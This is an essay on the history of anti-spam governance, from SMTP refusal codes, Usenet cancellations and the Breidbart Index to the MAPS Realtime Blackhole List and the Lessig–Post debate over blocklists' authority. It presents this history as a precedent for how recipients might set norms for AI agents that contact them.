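# Anti-Spam Governance as a Precedent for Recipients Setting Norms for AI Agents

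## How email is delivered and who can refuse it

Anti-spam governance is the set of technical measures, private rules and laws that determine which bulk email reaches people's inboxes. It took shape from the mid-1990s, as commercial mailers found they could email huge numbers of strangers for almost nothing. The United States had no federal spam law until 2003. By then, people on the receiving end had built much of the system themselves, first as administrators and volunteers and later as employees of the companies that host mailboxes for the public. A business that sends newsletters today must follow rules those companies wrote.

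AI agents now put other people in a similar position. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or using websites, with limited human direction. Suppose a woman who is moving house asks an agent to find her a removal firm. The agent looks up twenty firms, emails each for a quote and negotiates with the three cheapest. The woman is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Each firm is a counterparty, meaning anyone else the agent contacts, deals with or makes demands on. The woman chose the agent and can instruct it, whereas the firms did not choose it and most of them will spend time on a quote that leads to no work.

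Email offers about thirty years of evidence on whether the recipients of automated action may set the rules for it, and whether this works. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, treat spam filtering as one of four forerunners of AI agents, alongside ad blockers, recommender systems and automated financial advisers. They focus on whether a tool serves its own user. The removal firms are on the other side of the transaction, in a position closer to that of people who receive spam.

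### From sending server to inbox

Suppose a shop emails a newsletter to a customer called Anna. The shop's mail server looks up Anna's domain in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, to find the machine that receives mail for that domain. It then connects to that machine, and the two exchange commands and replies under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. Under a revision of the standard, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), the sending server normally issues one command at a time and waits for the reply. Every reply starts with a three-digit code, and the first digit shows the outcome. A 2 means success and a 3 means "go on". A 4 means a temporary failure, so the sender should try again later, and a 5 means a permanent failure, so the sender should not repeat the same request.

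The receiver, the organisation that runs Anna's mail server, learns more at each step and can stop the exchange at any of them.

| Step | What the receiver learns | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The numerical (IP) address of the sending machine | Refuse or defer, for instance because a blocklist includes the address |
| Greeting (EHLO, formerly HELO) | The name the sending server gives for itself | Refuse or defer |
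| Return address (MAIL) | Where error reports should go | Refuse or defer |
| Recipients (RCPT) | Whom the message is for | Refuse or defer some recipients or all of them |
| Content (DATA) | The headers and text | Refuse, defer or accept |
| After acceptance | Nothing new from the sender | Deliver to the inbox, file as spam or delete |

*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) measured how far spam gets along this path when it is sent through residential proxies, services that hide the origin of traffic by routing it through household internet connections. Receiving servers turned away 36.26% of the connections before the greeting and closed another 40.04% before the sender had named a recipient. They accepted 24.0% of the connections that got as far as transmitting messages and rejected the rest. Fewer than 6 connections in 100 therefore ended in delivery, but those carried 104,299 emails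 to 939,679 recipients. According to the error messages, content filters caused 69.49% of delivery failures, blocklists of IP addresses caused 30.19%, and failed authentication, the technical check that a message comes from the domain it names, caused only 0.31%. These proportions may not hold for spam in general, because mail from household connections is unusually suspect.

Commercial mail gets through much more easily. *Delivery Benchmark Q2 2024* (2024), by the email delivery company Postmastery, reports that Google refused 0.55% of messages and deferred 0.72%. Mimecast, which filters mail for businesses, refused 4.41% and deferred 10.39%. Such benchmarks count any message that isn't refused as delivered, even if it lands in the spam folder.

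A receiver can use deferral to test a sender. Under a technique called greylisting, the receiver deliberately answers a first delivery attempt with a temporary failure. Reputable servers try again after several minutes, whereas many spamming programs keep no record of failed attempts and never retry. Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022), in *Not that Simple*, ran greylisting on test servers and found that it cut spam by roughly half without impairing regular delivery. Greylisting does delay mail, and a message is lost if the sender's software does not retry.

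Once the receiver has accepted the content, it is responsible for the message and must either deliver it or report the failure. In practice, some receivers delete accepted mail without telling anyone. Klensin concedes that practice permits this but calls it "extremely dangerous", and would limit it to cases of very high confidence that a message is fraudulent, risky or otherwise inappropriate. If the receiver refuses the newsletter, the shop gets a code and usually a line of explanation. If the receiver accepts the newsletter and then sends it to the spam folder or deletes it, the shop's server has already recorded the same success code as it would for the inbox.

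Receivers did not always have this power. In *On the Junk Mail Problem*, Postel (1975) noted that a computer on the ARPA Network, the internet's forerunner, could not selectively refuse messages and had to read everything that arrived. Postel thought it would be useful if it could decline messages from sources that were misbehaving or "simply annoying". Fifty years later, Klensin treats it as well established that a server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site running it, but warns that if sites overuse this right, people will no longer be able to count on email reaching everyone.

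Receivers' habits can become written norms, as happened with one small rule in SMTP. The 2008 version forbade a receiver to refuse mail only because the name in the greeting did not match the sending machine's address. Many receivers refused such mail anyway. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) now allows the refusal and describes it as part of established anti-abuse practice. In November 2026, the document was awaiting publication by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues email's technical standards. Only about a dozen people took part in the working group responsible for the revision, according to the IETF's approval text for *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*.

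### Who pays for a message

The original email protocol was designed to deliver mail reliably and efficiently, and it did nothing to verify the sender. Even now, Klensin acknowledges, fairly casual users can connect directly to a mail server and forge a message that will fool a naive reader. Until the late 1990s, many servers also relayed mail for anyone by default, as Holzbauer and colleagues recount, so a spammer could send mail through a stranger's server as well as under a stranger's name.

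The protocol also did not charge for sending. In *DON'T SPEW*, an early IETF guide to mass unsolicited mail, Hambridge and Lunde (1999) observed that the internet had no end-to-end accounting or recovery of costs. A sender of paper mail pays for every envelope, but an email sender who has paid for a machine and a connection can send each additional message for almost nothing. SMTP even encourages senders to transmit a single copy of a message for all the recipients at one destination, leaving the receiver to make the copies.

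The IETF's *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* calculated how much of a provider's storage spam could take up. A 10-kilobyte message sent to 10,000 customers used 100 megabytes without warning, and forty such mailings filled a typical new disk of the time. Many people still dialled in to the internet by telephone, and customers who paid for connection time also paid to download the spam. Hambridge (1997), in a draft of *DON'T SPEW*, concluded that the recipient bore most of the cost, and asked whether anyone would pay to receive paper junk mail.

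Storage has since become cheap, but attention has not. Some invented figures make the imbalance plain. If a mailer pays a hundredth of a cent per message and earns $20 from each sale, one sale in 200,000 messages covers the cost of sending. If each of the 200,000 recipients takes two seconds to delete the message, together they lose about 111 hours. In general a mailing pays whenever

response rate > cost per message ÷ profit per sale,

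and the recipients' time appears nowhere in the condition. A mailer therefore has little reason to leave out people who are unlikely to be interested. In 2004 Bill Gates, then at Microsoft, proposed to correct this with a form of email postage, but as Issues in Science and Technology's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* recounts, the belief that access should be completely free prevailed.

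Receivers still handle a large volume of spam. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, including scams and malicious mail. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day.

### What counts as spam

Spam is usually defined as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk. Spamhaus, which publishes some of the most widely used blocklists, regards unsolicited job enquiries and first approaches to businesses as normal, along with bulk mail that subscribers have asked for. It counts a message as spam when it is one of many with substantively identical content and the recipient has not given verifiable permission. Its more technical definition depends on whether the recipient's identity and context are irrelevant because the message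 would suit many other people equally well.

The definition disregards content. A charity appeal and a fraudulent offer are equally spam if the sender mailed them in bulk without permission. The University of Oregon's *The working definition of spam* gives a practical reason for this neutrality. Because those who block spam do not judge what anyone has to say, they can answer the criticism that they are suppressing free expression. According to the same course notes, no fixed number of messages makes a mailing "bulk".

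That vagueness already matters for the woman seeking quotes from removal firms. Twenty nearly identical requests might suit any firm in town, so they come close to meeting Spamhaus's technical test for spam. But Spamhaus also lists sales enquiries as an example of normal unsolicited mail, and removal firms publish their addresses hoping to receive them.

### Three receiving parties

Discussions of spam often use "recipients" to cover three parties that can want different things. The recipient is the person who reads the mail. The receiver runs the server that accepts or refuses that mail, and may be the recipient's employer, an internet provider or a public mailbox provider such as Gmail. A blocklist operator publishes a list of addresses or domains that it considers bad sources, but does not run the recipient's mailbox or mail server. Receivers decide whether to consult the list and what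 to do with a match.

Blocklist operators and internet providers even define spam differently. *Define "spam"* (2010), an article by Word to the Wise, a consultancy that advises bulk senders, explains that Spamhaus and some other blocklist operators define it by whether the recipient gave permission. They keep addresses that they have never given to anyone, called spamtraps, and list a machine that sends mail to one, because they reason that its owner is probably mailing many other people without consent. According to the version of the article on CircleID, many large internet providers instead counted whatever their users complained about as spam. That spared them arguments with senders over who had consented to what.

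The two rules can classify the same email differently, even in ordinary cases. Say Anna signed up for the shop's newsletter two years ago, forgot about it and now presses the "report spam" button. The shop had her permission, so its newsletter is not spam by Spamhaus's definition, but her complaint counts against the shop with a provider that goes by complaints. Conversely, a theatre that buys a list of addresses and announces its new season to all of them has sent spam by Spamhaus's definition, even if Anna is happy to get the email and buys tickets. A sender can also be listed for emailing a spamtrap even if no reader has objected.

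Receivers also have their own interests. An employer may block newsletters that its staff enjoy, and a provider short of capacity may refuse all mail from a network to block a few bad machines on it. Recipients can sometimes switch providers, which gives public mailbox hosts some reason to respect their wishes. But employees cannot move their work addresses to another provider, and people cannot easily object to losing a message they never knew existed. A rule made by a receiver or a blocklist operator is therefore evidence of what recipients want only when something connects the rule to their wishes, such as complaints, a setting they control, or a real choice of provider.

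Well before commercial spam arrived, network users argued over who should make and enforce the rules. According to Issues in Science and Technology, some wanted to leave punishment to system administrators, while others thought rules needed democratic approval. On LambdaMOO, an early online community, users drafted petitions for technical changes, debated them and voted on them.

### Four tests

Four questions apply to any regime of this kind, whether it governs bulk mailers or AI agents: whether it changes senders' behavior, how often it makes mistakes, whether those it affects can contest it, and whose preferences it reflects.

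Filters can protect inboxes very well without changing how spammers behave. Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, yet by Kaspersky's count nearly half of all email was still spam in 2025. Spammers keep sending because each failed message costs them so little. A shop that needs to reach its customers has far more reason to adapt, so evidence of changed conduct has to distinguish between senders who have something to lose from being blocked and those who don't.

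A false positive is a wanted or legitimate message, sender or agent that a regime wrongly blocks. These errors are hard to detect because the person who would have wanted the message usually doesn't know it is missing. A high rate of blocked spam is therefore weak evidence that a filter works well unless the rate of blocked legitimate mail is also known. Holzbauer and colleagues found that a server accepting only encrypted connections over IPv6, the newer version of internet addressing, could stop more spam than greylisting does but would also reject a large share of legitimate email.

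To contest a decision, a sender must learn of it, find out the reason and reach somebody who can reverse it. Gamba and colleagues describe the early volunteer blocklists as relatively open because operators published their criteria and listed parties could ask to be removed. Large providers later trained filters on their own data, and senders get no explanation from these filters when a message fails to arrive. Recipients need some recourse too, since they also lose out when a message is wrongly blocked.

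Better outcomes for recipients do not show whose preferences a regime expresses. Gamba and colleagues find that as filtering moved to the large providers, inboxes improved substantially, but the organised capacity to challenge those providers' filtering collapsed. They leave open whether the improvement required this loss.

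## Usenet cancellations and the first blocklists, 1994 to 2003

The first organised response to spam came from the users and administrators of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web. Usenet had no central computer; each participating university or internet provider ran a news server that stored posts and passed copies to other servers. People who broke the network's customs could expect a rebuke. In *Status of Investigations*, the internet engineer Paul Vixie reproduces an early one, in which a mass mailer is told to apologise to the mailing lists it had targeted. Rebukes work only on people who care about the customs, and by the mid-1990s many new users did not know them. In *net.wars*, Grossman (1997) estimates that the number of internet users grew from 30 million in early 1994 to as many as 60 million three years later.

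### The Green Card posting

On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter, a lawyer in Arizona, ran a program that posted one advertisement to thousands of Usenet groups. Issues in Science and Technology puts the number at more than 5,500, and *Habermas@Discourse.Net* (Froomkin, 2003) at about 6,000. Canter and a fellow lawyer, Martha Siegel, were offering to help immigrants enter the US government's "green card" lottery for permanent residence. The advertisement did not mention that applicants could get the forms from the government and apply for free.

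Canter's method made the posting especially disruptive. Someone with a message for several groups would normally cross-post it, sending a single message that listed all the groups. Each server then stored one copy, and readers who had seen it in one group did not see it again in the others. Canter's program instead posted a separate copy to every group, so servers had to store every copy and readers saw the advertisement again in each group they read.

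Froomkin reports that the two lawyers received 20,000 complaints by email, along with reams of junk faxes. Some people sent "mailbombs", which were long, irrelevant messages meant to clog a mailbox. The traffic crashed the computer of the lawyers' provider more than fifteen times, presumably cutting off its other customers each time, and the provider closed the lawyers' account. A second provider, Netcom, did the same after Canter promised in a television interview to spam again. Froomkin found no sign that anyone had coordinated the response. Thousands of people had independently pressed "reply".

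Canter and Siegel did not apologise. In *How to Make a Fortune on the Information Superhighway*, published later that year, they argued that the customs of network users had no legal force. In their view, entrepreneurs were free to exploit the new market and owed nothing to an imaginary community whose codes conflicted with the laws of "more substantive lands" such as the United States. They reported that the posting had brought in slightly more than 1,000 clients and $100,000.

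Canter and Siegel were right that Usenet's customs were not law. But their argument also worked against them, because the servers' owners had never promised to carry their advertisement. Administrators could delete it from their own machines without showing that the pair had broken a law.

### Cancel messages

Usenet software already had a command, the cancel message, that instructed each server receiving it to delete its copy of a specified post. In theory only the author could cancel a post, but anyone with some technical skill could forge the author's name. Most servers obeyed cancel messages, but some ignored them because they could be forged.

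In 1994 an anonymous volunteer called Cancelmoose began using forged cancels against spam. After each round, Cancelmoose announced the cancellations in a newsgroup about network abuse and invited readers to discuss whether they were reasonable. According to Froomkin, the newsgroup's regulars approved, and one guide to the group praised Cancelmoose as even-handed and quick to respond to criticism.

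Other volunteers adopted similar habits. The *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ* (Southwick, 1996) says that cancellers checked the spam themselves, announced what they had done and marked their cancels with the label "cyberspam". Administrators who disagreed with the practice could set their servers to ignore everything with that label. The newsgroup that carried the announcements also allowed one reply from anyone who had lost posts or an account after a report there. This gave posters notice and a chance to respond, but only after the deletion. Southwick made no grand claims for the volunteers' authority, explaining that they cancelled spam because they hated it, because it felt good and because they could.

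Some cancellers were much less accountable. Skirvin (1999) reports in *Cancel Messages* that one program, Cosmo Roadkill, was cancelling most of Usenet's spam. It made mistakes, and its operator never answered complaints. Cancellers also disagreed about whether they needed permission. In July 1998 a family of newsgroups called free.* started afresh with a rule against cancels, and some cancellers were outraged that its founders had not consulted them. Others replied that a canceller who ignored a group's wishes was no better than a vandal, and Skirvin does not record any settlement of the dispute.

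Cancelmoose meanwhile wrote NoCeM (pronounced "no see 'em"), software for a milder approach. A volunteer published a list of posts that were not worth reading, instead of ordering servers to delete them. Server operators and individual readers then chose whose lists to trust and whether to delete the posts, hide them or ignore the advice. Email blocklists later divided the work in much the same way, except that the operator of the receiving mail server usually chose, rather than the individual reader.

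### The Breidbart Index

Cancellers needed a limit that other administrators would accept. Southwick said somebody would act at about 20 copies. Cancelmoose refused to name a figure, reasoning that spammers would stop one copy short. Rahul Dhesi, an early advocate of cancelling, wanted a limit of five copies in ten days.

A plain count of copies also ignored cross-posting. Seth Breidbart therefore devised an index that adds up the square root of the number of groups each copy reaches:

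BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of copies, n₁ is the number of groups that the first copy reaches, and so on. *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) gives the example of two copies, one posted to 9 groups and the other to 16. The index is √9 + √16 = 3 + 4 = 7. Volunteers could cancel the posts once the index reached 20 within 45 days.

Suppose a software seller wants to reach 36 groups. The score depends on how the seller does it.

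| Method | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| One message cross-posted to 36 groups | √36 | 6 |
| Four messages, each to nine groups | 4 × √9 | 12 |
| Nine messages, each to four groups | 9 × √4 | 18 |
| 36 separate messages | 36 × √1 | 36 |

Only the last method passes the threshold of 20. A seller who used the third method would reach it by cross-posting one more message to four groups within the 45 days, since 18 + √4 = 20. The Green Card advertisement, posted separately to 5,500 groups, would have scored 5,500. The square root gives a lower score to cross-posting, which puts less load on servers and readers than separate copies do. A single message would have to be cross-posted to 400 groups to score 20, more than Usenet software allowed.

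Skirvin and Lewis stress that the index, like Spamhaus's definition of spam, did not depend on content. Leaving content out helped keep administrators in agreement. Many disliked posts formatted as web pages, for instance, but Skirvin explains that they did not cancel them, and that stretching the definitions to include them would probably have destroyed the consensus. Volunteers also stopped cancelling posts for breach of copyright, partly because most administrators wanted to stay out of legal matters.

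The arithmetic still depended on judging which posts were copies of one another. Skirvin and Lewis counted posts as "substantively identical" if they advertised the same service or differed only by small changes for each newsgroup. Without such a rule, a spammer could have escaped by rewording each copy.

One notorious program posted under the name Serdar Argic, claiming that Armenians had committed genocide against Turks, the reverse of what most historians believe. It apparently searched certain groups for the word "Turkey" and posted long replies, including one to a joke about Christmas leftovers. At times these replies drowned out almost everything else. Froomkin explains that attempts to stop the program usually failed because it posted to fewer than twenty groups and its messages were not exact copies. Its site also got its Usenet connection from UUNET, a large provider that considered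 itself bound to serve all customers. A limit based on volume across many groups protected Usenet as a whole much better than it protected the readers of one group.

### The Usenet Death Penalty

Cancelling posts one by one had little effect on providers that tolerated spammers. Most administrators disliked spam and closed offenders' accounts, but as the software became simpler and hardware cheaper, spammers could run their own servers and no longer needed those administrators. Volunteers responded with the Usenet Death Penalty, which applied to every post from a site, regardless of who wrote it.

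The penalty had two forms. In the passive form, individual administrators stopped accepting posts from the site. Skirvin calls this widely accepted, since each administrator decided only for one server. In the active form, which was far more controversial, volunteers sent cancel messages for everything the site's users posted. Anyone could propose an active penalty in the newsgroup on network abuse. If the discussion reached a consensus, volunteers usually notified the provider and gave it five working days to change its policies.

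CNN's *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997) reports that a loose coalition of administrators began imposing the penalty on UUNET on 1 August 1997, cancelling all its traffic because it had allegedly failed to curb spam from its dial-up accounts. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* reports that such penalties forced both UUNET and CompuServe to change their practices. Brown (1996), in *a public complaint against WorkGroup Solutions Inc*, claimed that the penalties were extremely effective and seldom lasted more than 24 hours, and cited the online service Prodigy as the latest case. Skirvin thought the threat was enough for most providers.

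Brown and Skirvin both belonged to the anti-spam community, so they were not neutral judges. Still, large providers had customers and reputations to protect, so it is plausible that they gave in quickly. The technical effect was less uniform, because EarthLink and America Online ignored cancel messages. Under the penalty that volunteers proposed against the provider @Home, its customers' posts would still have appeared on those two services. Internet News also reported that @Home might have needed costly hardware upgrades to close the loophole spammers were using.

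An active penalty silenced every customer of the provider, and most of them had done nothing wrong. Froomkin describes angry reactions from these customers and some soul-searching among the volunteers. One published defense was that the administrators who owned Usenet's machines had agreed on the rules and had given trusted volunteers a sort of licence to enforce them, which the administrators could withdraw. Bell (1998) likewise stressed that the penalty was voluntary and that site administrators were responsible for taking part.

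That consent was limited. The standard news software carried out cancels by default, so a site could help enforce a penalty that no one there had considered. The provider's customers had no vote, and neither did readers elsewhere who might have wanted to see their posts.

### The Realtime Blackhole List

Email has no equivalent of Usenet's cancel message, so nobody outside the receiving organisation can delete a message once it has arrived. Receivers therefore had to stop spam before accepting it. Spammers made this harder by sending through open relays, mail servers that forward messages for anyone. To reach a million mailboxes, a spammer could send the message to 1,000 relays and have each deliver it to 1,000 mailboxes. Many receivers that would have refused mail directly from the spammer accepted it from the relays.

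In 1997 Vixie and another engineer, Dave Rand, began listing the IP addresses that had sent them spam or otherwise behaved objectionably. An early target was Cyber Promotions, a bulk mailer that sent its messages through relays to avoid blocks, according to the Berkman Center's *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, notes from a 1999 Harvard class where Vixie spoke. Other network operators asked to use the list, which became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL). Vixie and Rand soon ran it through an organisation called the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

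They first distributed the RBL through the Border Gateway Protocol, the system networks use to exchange routes to each range of addresses. A subscriber's router discarded anything sent to the listed addresses, which cut off all traffic with them, including web pages. Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie, thought it was enough to refuse email. Vixie (2008) recalls in *History Question* that on 3 October 1997 Ziegast converted the list into records in the domain name system (DNS) and wrote four lines of code that let a mail server look up an address.

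The DNS version soon became the more popular one. In February 1998, according to a news report Froomkin cites, 80 administrators were blocking the roughly 400 listed sites at their routers, while thousands of others consulted the list remotely.

DNS blocklists still use the same basic method. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) illustrates it with an imaginary list, bad.example.com. Suppose the shop sending Anna its newsletter has a mail server at 192.0.2.99, and Anna's provider uses this list.

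1. The shop's server connects, and the provider's server sees the address 192.0.2.99.
2. The provider's server reverses the order of the four numbers and adds the name of the list, giving 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. The reversal is needed because an IP address runs from the general to the specific, while a domain name runs the other way.
3. The provider's server looks up this name in the DNS. If it finds no record, the address is not on the list.
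4. If the address is on the list, the reply is a code, usually 127.0.0.2. This looks like an IP address but serves only to mean "listed". A separate text record may give the reason.
5. The provider's server applies its own policy. It can refuse the connection and send the reason back to the shop, or count the listing as one factor in a spam score.

A provider that uses the list trusts the blocklist operator to run part of its server. Some lists return different codes for different problems, such as 127.0.0.2 for an open relay and 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware. Levine observes that most mail servers treat any code simply as a listing.

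People could also misread the answers. *RBL Update* (Vixie, 1998) describes a company whose mail server had an address ending in ".2". One of its customers looked the address up by hand but forgot to reverse the numbers, and so checked an address beginning with "2". The RBL listed that entire range because nobody was supposed to be using it. The customer concluded that the company was a spammer and cancelled a leased line. Vixie offered to explain, but it was too late.

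### Who MAPS listed, and why

MAPS listed more than the machines that sent spam. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) explains that MAPS also listed networks that left relays open and those that provided "spam support services", such as hosting a web page that a bulk mailer advertised. By 1999 it was listing sellers of spamming software even if they had never sent spam. MAPS included those who made spam possible or profitable, since a spammer could easily change addresses but still needed somewhere to send customers.

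It was not always clear what counted as spam. Network Solutions, a company that registered domain names, had mailed people at the addresses they gave when they registered. Vixie (1998), in *RBL quandry*, discussed whether MAPS should treat the company like any other candidate for listing. One network operator compared the mailings to a credit card company sending junk mail to its own cardholders, and thought them annoying but not spam.

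MAPS based its authority on the property rights of receivers. Its published rationale, which Froomkin reproduces, maintained that "No Internet user has any fundamental right to send you e-mail" and that all communication on the internet was consensual. MAPS was exercising its own right to refuse traffic, and other networks could copy its choices or make different ones. This was a strong reply to Canter and Siegel, but it was less convincing for customers of the networks that used the list, because it was normally their provider who gave or withheld consent. Owen, a network operator who defended the RBL, was answering someone who objected to this and insisted that nobody could block mail addressed to them without their explicit permission.

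### Pressure through a provider's customers

A listing could affect everyone who shared a mail server with a spammer. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers and leaves its relay open. If MAPS lists the relay, some messages from ordinary customers bounce, with an error that refers the senders to the RBL's website. They call the provider, which has to pay staff to answer the calls and may lose customers to competitors. The provider closes the relay once the calls and lost customers cost more than the repair.

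In June 1998 MAPS listed the mail servers of Microsoft's online service MSN, which had more than two million customers, because spammers were relaying through them. Vixie recounts that MSN first moved its relays to different addresses, and that its support staff then told customers that only the receiving systems could remove the block. Customers kept calling, and after three and a half days Microsoft agreed to stop relaying mail for outsiders. MAPS removed the listing once Microsoft promised a date, before Microsoft had made the change. MAPS was still getting about two complaints a minute from MSN customers who were only then finding their bounced messages.

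The MSN case is good evidence that a blocklist could change how a very large company behaved. But MSN was a legitimate business with an insecure server, and it had a lot to lose. A professional spammer who lost one relay could look for another.

A spam filter that blocks a family letter has made a mistake, known as a false positive, but when the RBL blocked letters from MSN customers, their complaints helped bring about the result MAPS wanted. MAPS did try to limit the damage. Owen credited the RBL team with investigating thoroughly and listing the smallest number of machines that would stop the problem. Vixie admitted to the Harvard class that mothers sometimes could not email their children at college, and called this a necessary evil. MAPS could hardly know how many wanted messages were lost, because the losses were spread across thousands of other organisations' servers.

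In practice, subscribers limited this power because they could stop using the RBL at any time, and MAPS had no influence without them. Vixie wrote that whenever MAPS listed something large, subscribers asked whether it had gone crazy.

### Human review, ORBS and the case of MIT

MAPS had people investigate before it listed a network. Vixie stressed in 1998 that volunteers researched the sources of spam and helped administrators repair their servers. Vixie personally made the decision to list because people would sue the founder. MAPS said it almost always removed a relay as soon as its operator got in touch and seemed cooperative.

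According to Vixie's account to the Harvard class, ORBS, the Open Relay Behavior-modification System, was an automated system that found insecure relays and listed them without notice. Its operator, Alan Brown, who had praised the Usenet Death Penalty, first called it the DorkSlayers RBL. He changed the name after Vixie complained that people were sending MAPS hate mail about sites on Brown's list. Many networks used both lists, since a mail server that could query one could easily query another.

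The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended up on both. Its network manager told the class that MIT had too many computers on campus to stay off ORBS. After repeated listings, ORBS had moved MIT to a "static" list, which took more begging to leave. Because of MIT's reputation, some companies that used ORBS made an exception for its mail, and others dropped ORBS altogether when they discovered that it listed MIT. The class notes call this "Justice for the Mighty". A small company with the same faulty server could not have counted on this treatment.

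The RBL's human review did not prevent a dispute either. MIT and MAPS disagreed about how much notice MIT had received. MIT's network manager also thought the RBL's relay test produced false positives because it sent only a couple of messages. MAPS eventually removed MIT from the list, and Vixie argued that its staff had been able to make an intelligent exception, which ORBS could not do. The comparison suggests that human review mattered most after a listing, when a sender needed someone to consider the circumstances.

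Human review was also slow and expensive. In 1999 Vixie reported that MAPS added about 80 spammers a week to the RBL and removed about half that number. It had five volunteers and three full-time staff, with funding from companies and its founders. That averaged about ten new listings and five removals per person each week, and the list grew by roughly 2,000 entries a year. Vixie acknowledged that the original design had not allowed for so many complaints. Any board member could take a network off the list even if another objected, which made removal easier.

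Outsiders had trouble checking how often MAPS was wrong. Anyone could look up a single address and find out why it was on the RBL, but MAPS showed the full list only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement, which it hoped would help it avoid libel claims. A listed sender could therefore contest its own entry, but researchers had no public list to sample.

### MAPS, Spamhaus and SpamCop

MAPS gradually divided its work among several lists. Vixie told network operators who still called it his project that a different person was in charge of each list. The RBL covered networks that supported spam. The Relay Spam Stopper, which Al Iverson had started independently, covered open relays that spammers had used. The Dial-up User List covered addresses that providers assigned to home customers, who would normally send mail through the provider's server. An entry on this last list meant only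 that mail coming directly from the address was suspicious, not that anyone was accused of spamming.

In 2001 MAPS began requiring a contract, and usually payment, from organisations that used the RBL. A former employee writing on Spam Resource sympathised with the decision, since so many organisations had been using the list for free, but predicted that the RBL would lose influence. With fewer subscribers, a listing would block less mail, and the listed networks would have less reason to reform. MAPS was also spending money on lawsuits, and its methods had divided legal scholars.

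Spamhaus and SpamCop, which both began in 1998, offered receivers other choices. Like MAPS, Spamhaus founder Steve Linford believed in putting pressure on providers. According to a book chapter published by O'Reilly, he wrote in 1998 that users could end spam by sending "a terabyte of complaints" to every provider that connected spammers. He had also defended an America Online feature that blocked mail from a list of domains only for users who switched it on, a choice the RBL did not give recipients. Spamhaus concentrated on the relatively small number of professional spammers. It kept public files on those that several providers had already thrown out, and in 2001 it started a blocklist whose entries its researchers chose by hand.

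SpamCop, created by the programmer Julian Haight, relied on reports from recipients. Anyone could submit an unwanted message, and the software traced it to the network it came from and drafted a complaint to that network's administrators. The same reports fed an automatic blocklist, which dropped an address after the reports stopped, so senders did not have to persuade a volunteer to remove them. But a report from someone who had forgotten signing up for a shop's emails would still count against the shop.

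## The dispute over blocklists' authority, 1996 to 2011

By 1998 the small staff of MAPS could make even Microsoft change how it ran its mail servers. Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, thought this was a bad way to govern a network. In a magazine column, *The Spam Wars* (1998), summarised by Stanford CIS, Lessig predicted a war between "spam vigilantes" and the internet providers that resisted them. In a passage that Froomkin reproduces, Lessig objected that the vigilantes were making policy for everyone while threatening a harsher boycott against anyone who complained or went to court. Lessig did not claim that they were wrong about how to stop spam.

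Lessig wanted people to make such decisions together, in a place where they could dissent without punishment. He admitted in the column that no such place existed online and that nobody knew what could replace the blocklists.

Lessig set out the wider argument in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). As Post summarises it, four things regulate what people do: law, markets, social norms and architecture (the physical or technical design of a place). Online, the architecture is software. A server that rejects every address on the RBL restrains a sender at least as firmly as a statute could. Lessig argued that choosing between designs means choosing between values such as privacy and free speech, and that a society should make those choices through politics.

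Lessig later proposed a law to replace the lists. *A Bounty on Spammers* (eWeek, 2002) still calls the list-makers vigilantes, though well-meaning ones. Ito (2003), in *Lessig on Spam*, liked Lessig's plan to require labels on spam and punish those who omitted them, but doubted that the punishment would work across borders. McCullagh (2003), in *A modest proposal to end spam*, reported that Lessig had staked his job on a law offering bounties, and noted that spam kept flooding in even though many American states already had spam laws.

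### Post's defence of the boycott

David Post, a law professor at Temple University, thought one could just as easily call the vigilantes activists. MAPS had power only because thousands of network operators had separately decided to use its list. Post considered this uncoordinated process a perfectly reasonable way to make network policy.

Post compared it with the way English develops. The rules of a language carry values and constrain what people can easily express, yet they emerge from the choices of individual speakers rather than from a ministry. Post thought most people would be alarmed by anyone who wanted to plan them. He argued that Lessig's fears assumed commerce would leave a few large companies imposing uniform rules. If many companies offered different rules, customers could leave those they disliked. Post also asked what would limit the collective power Lessig called for, since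 governments can enforce their decisions with physical force.

The comparison with language is weak because someone who rejects a new word can still talk to people who use it, whereas a sender on the RBL could not email the customers of any network that followed the list. Those customers might also have little say in the decision, as Post's own example shows. If Temple subscribed to the RBL and MAPS listed another provider, Temple's server could delete all of Post's mail to and from a correspondent at that provider. Temple would have made that choice, and Post could have escaped it only by using another mailbox or finding another employer.

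### Who chooses the list?

Post and Vixie took these arguments to a Harvard class in 1999. Jonathan Zittrain, who was leading it, spoke for the absent Lessig. According to the Berkman Center's notes, Zittrain complained that a private party was changing the world and that those affected had no recourse. Post replied that networks joined the boycott voluntarily, which was a form of accountability. He argued that MAPS was only shunning people, whereas a law would have to define spam, and the government could seize property or jail people to enforce it.

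MIT's network manager then pointed out that internet providers chose the list but imposed it on their customers. Anyone in Cambridge who wanted broadband had to buy it from MediaOne, so if MediaOne subscribed to the RBL, its customers could not avoid the list without giving up broadband.

Post answered that people chose their provider. Zittrain doubted that they knew enough about filtering to choose well, and Post replied that voters were poorly informed too. That is a fair reply to someone who assumes that legislation expresses what the public wants, but it has little relevance to the MediaOne customer, who had no other broadband provider to choose, however well informed.

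Another suggestion was that people use a mail service such as Hotmail instead of their internet provider's. This let them avoid their provider's mail server, but not necessarily the blocklist it used. Froomkin cites a November 1999 news report that Hotmail had started using the RBL itself.

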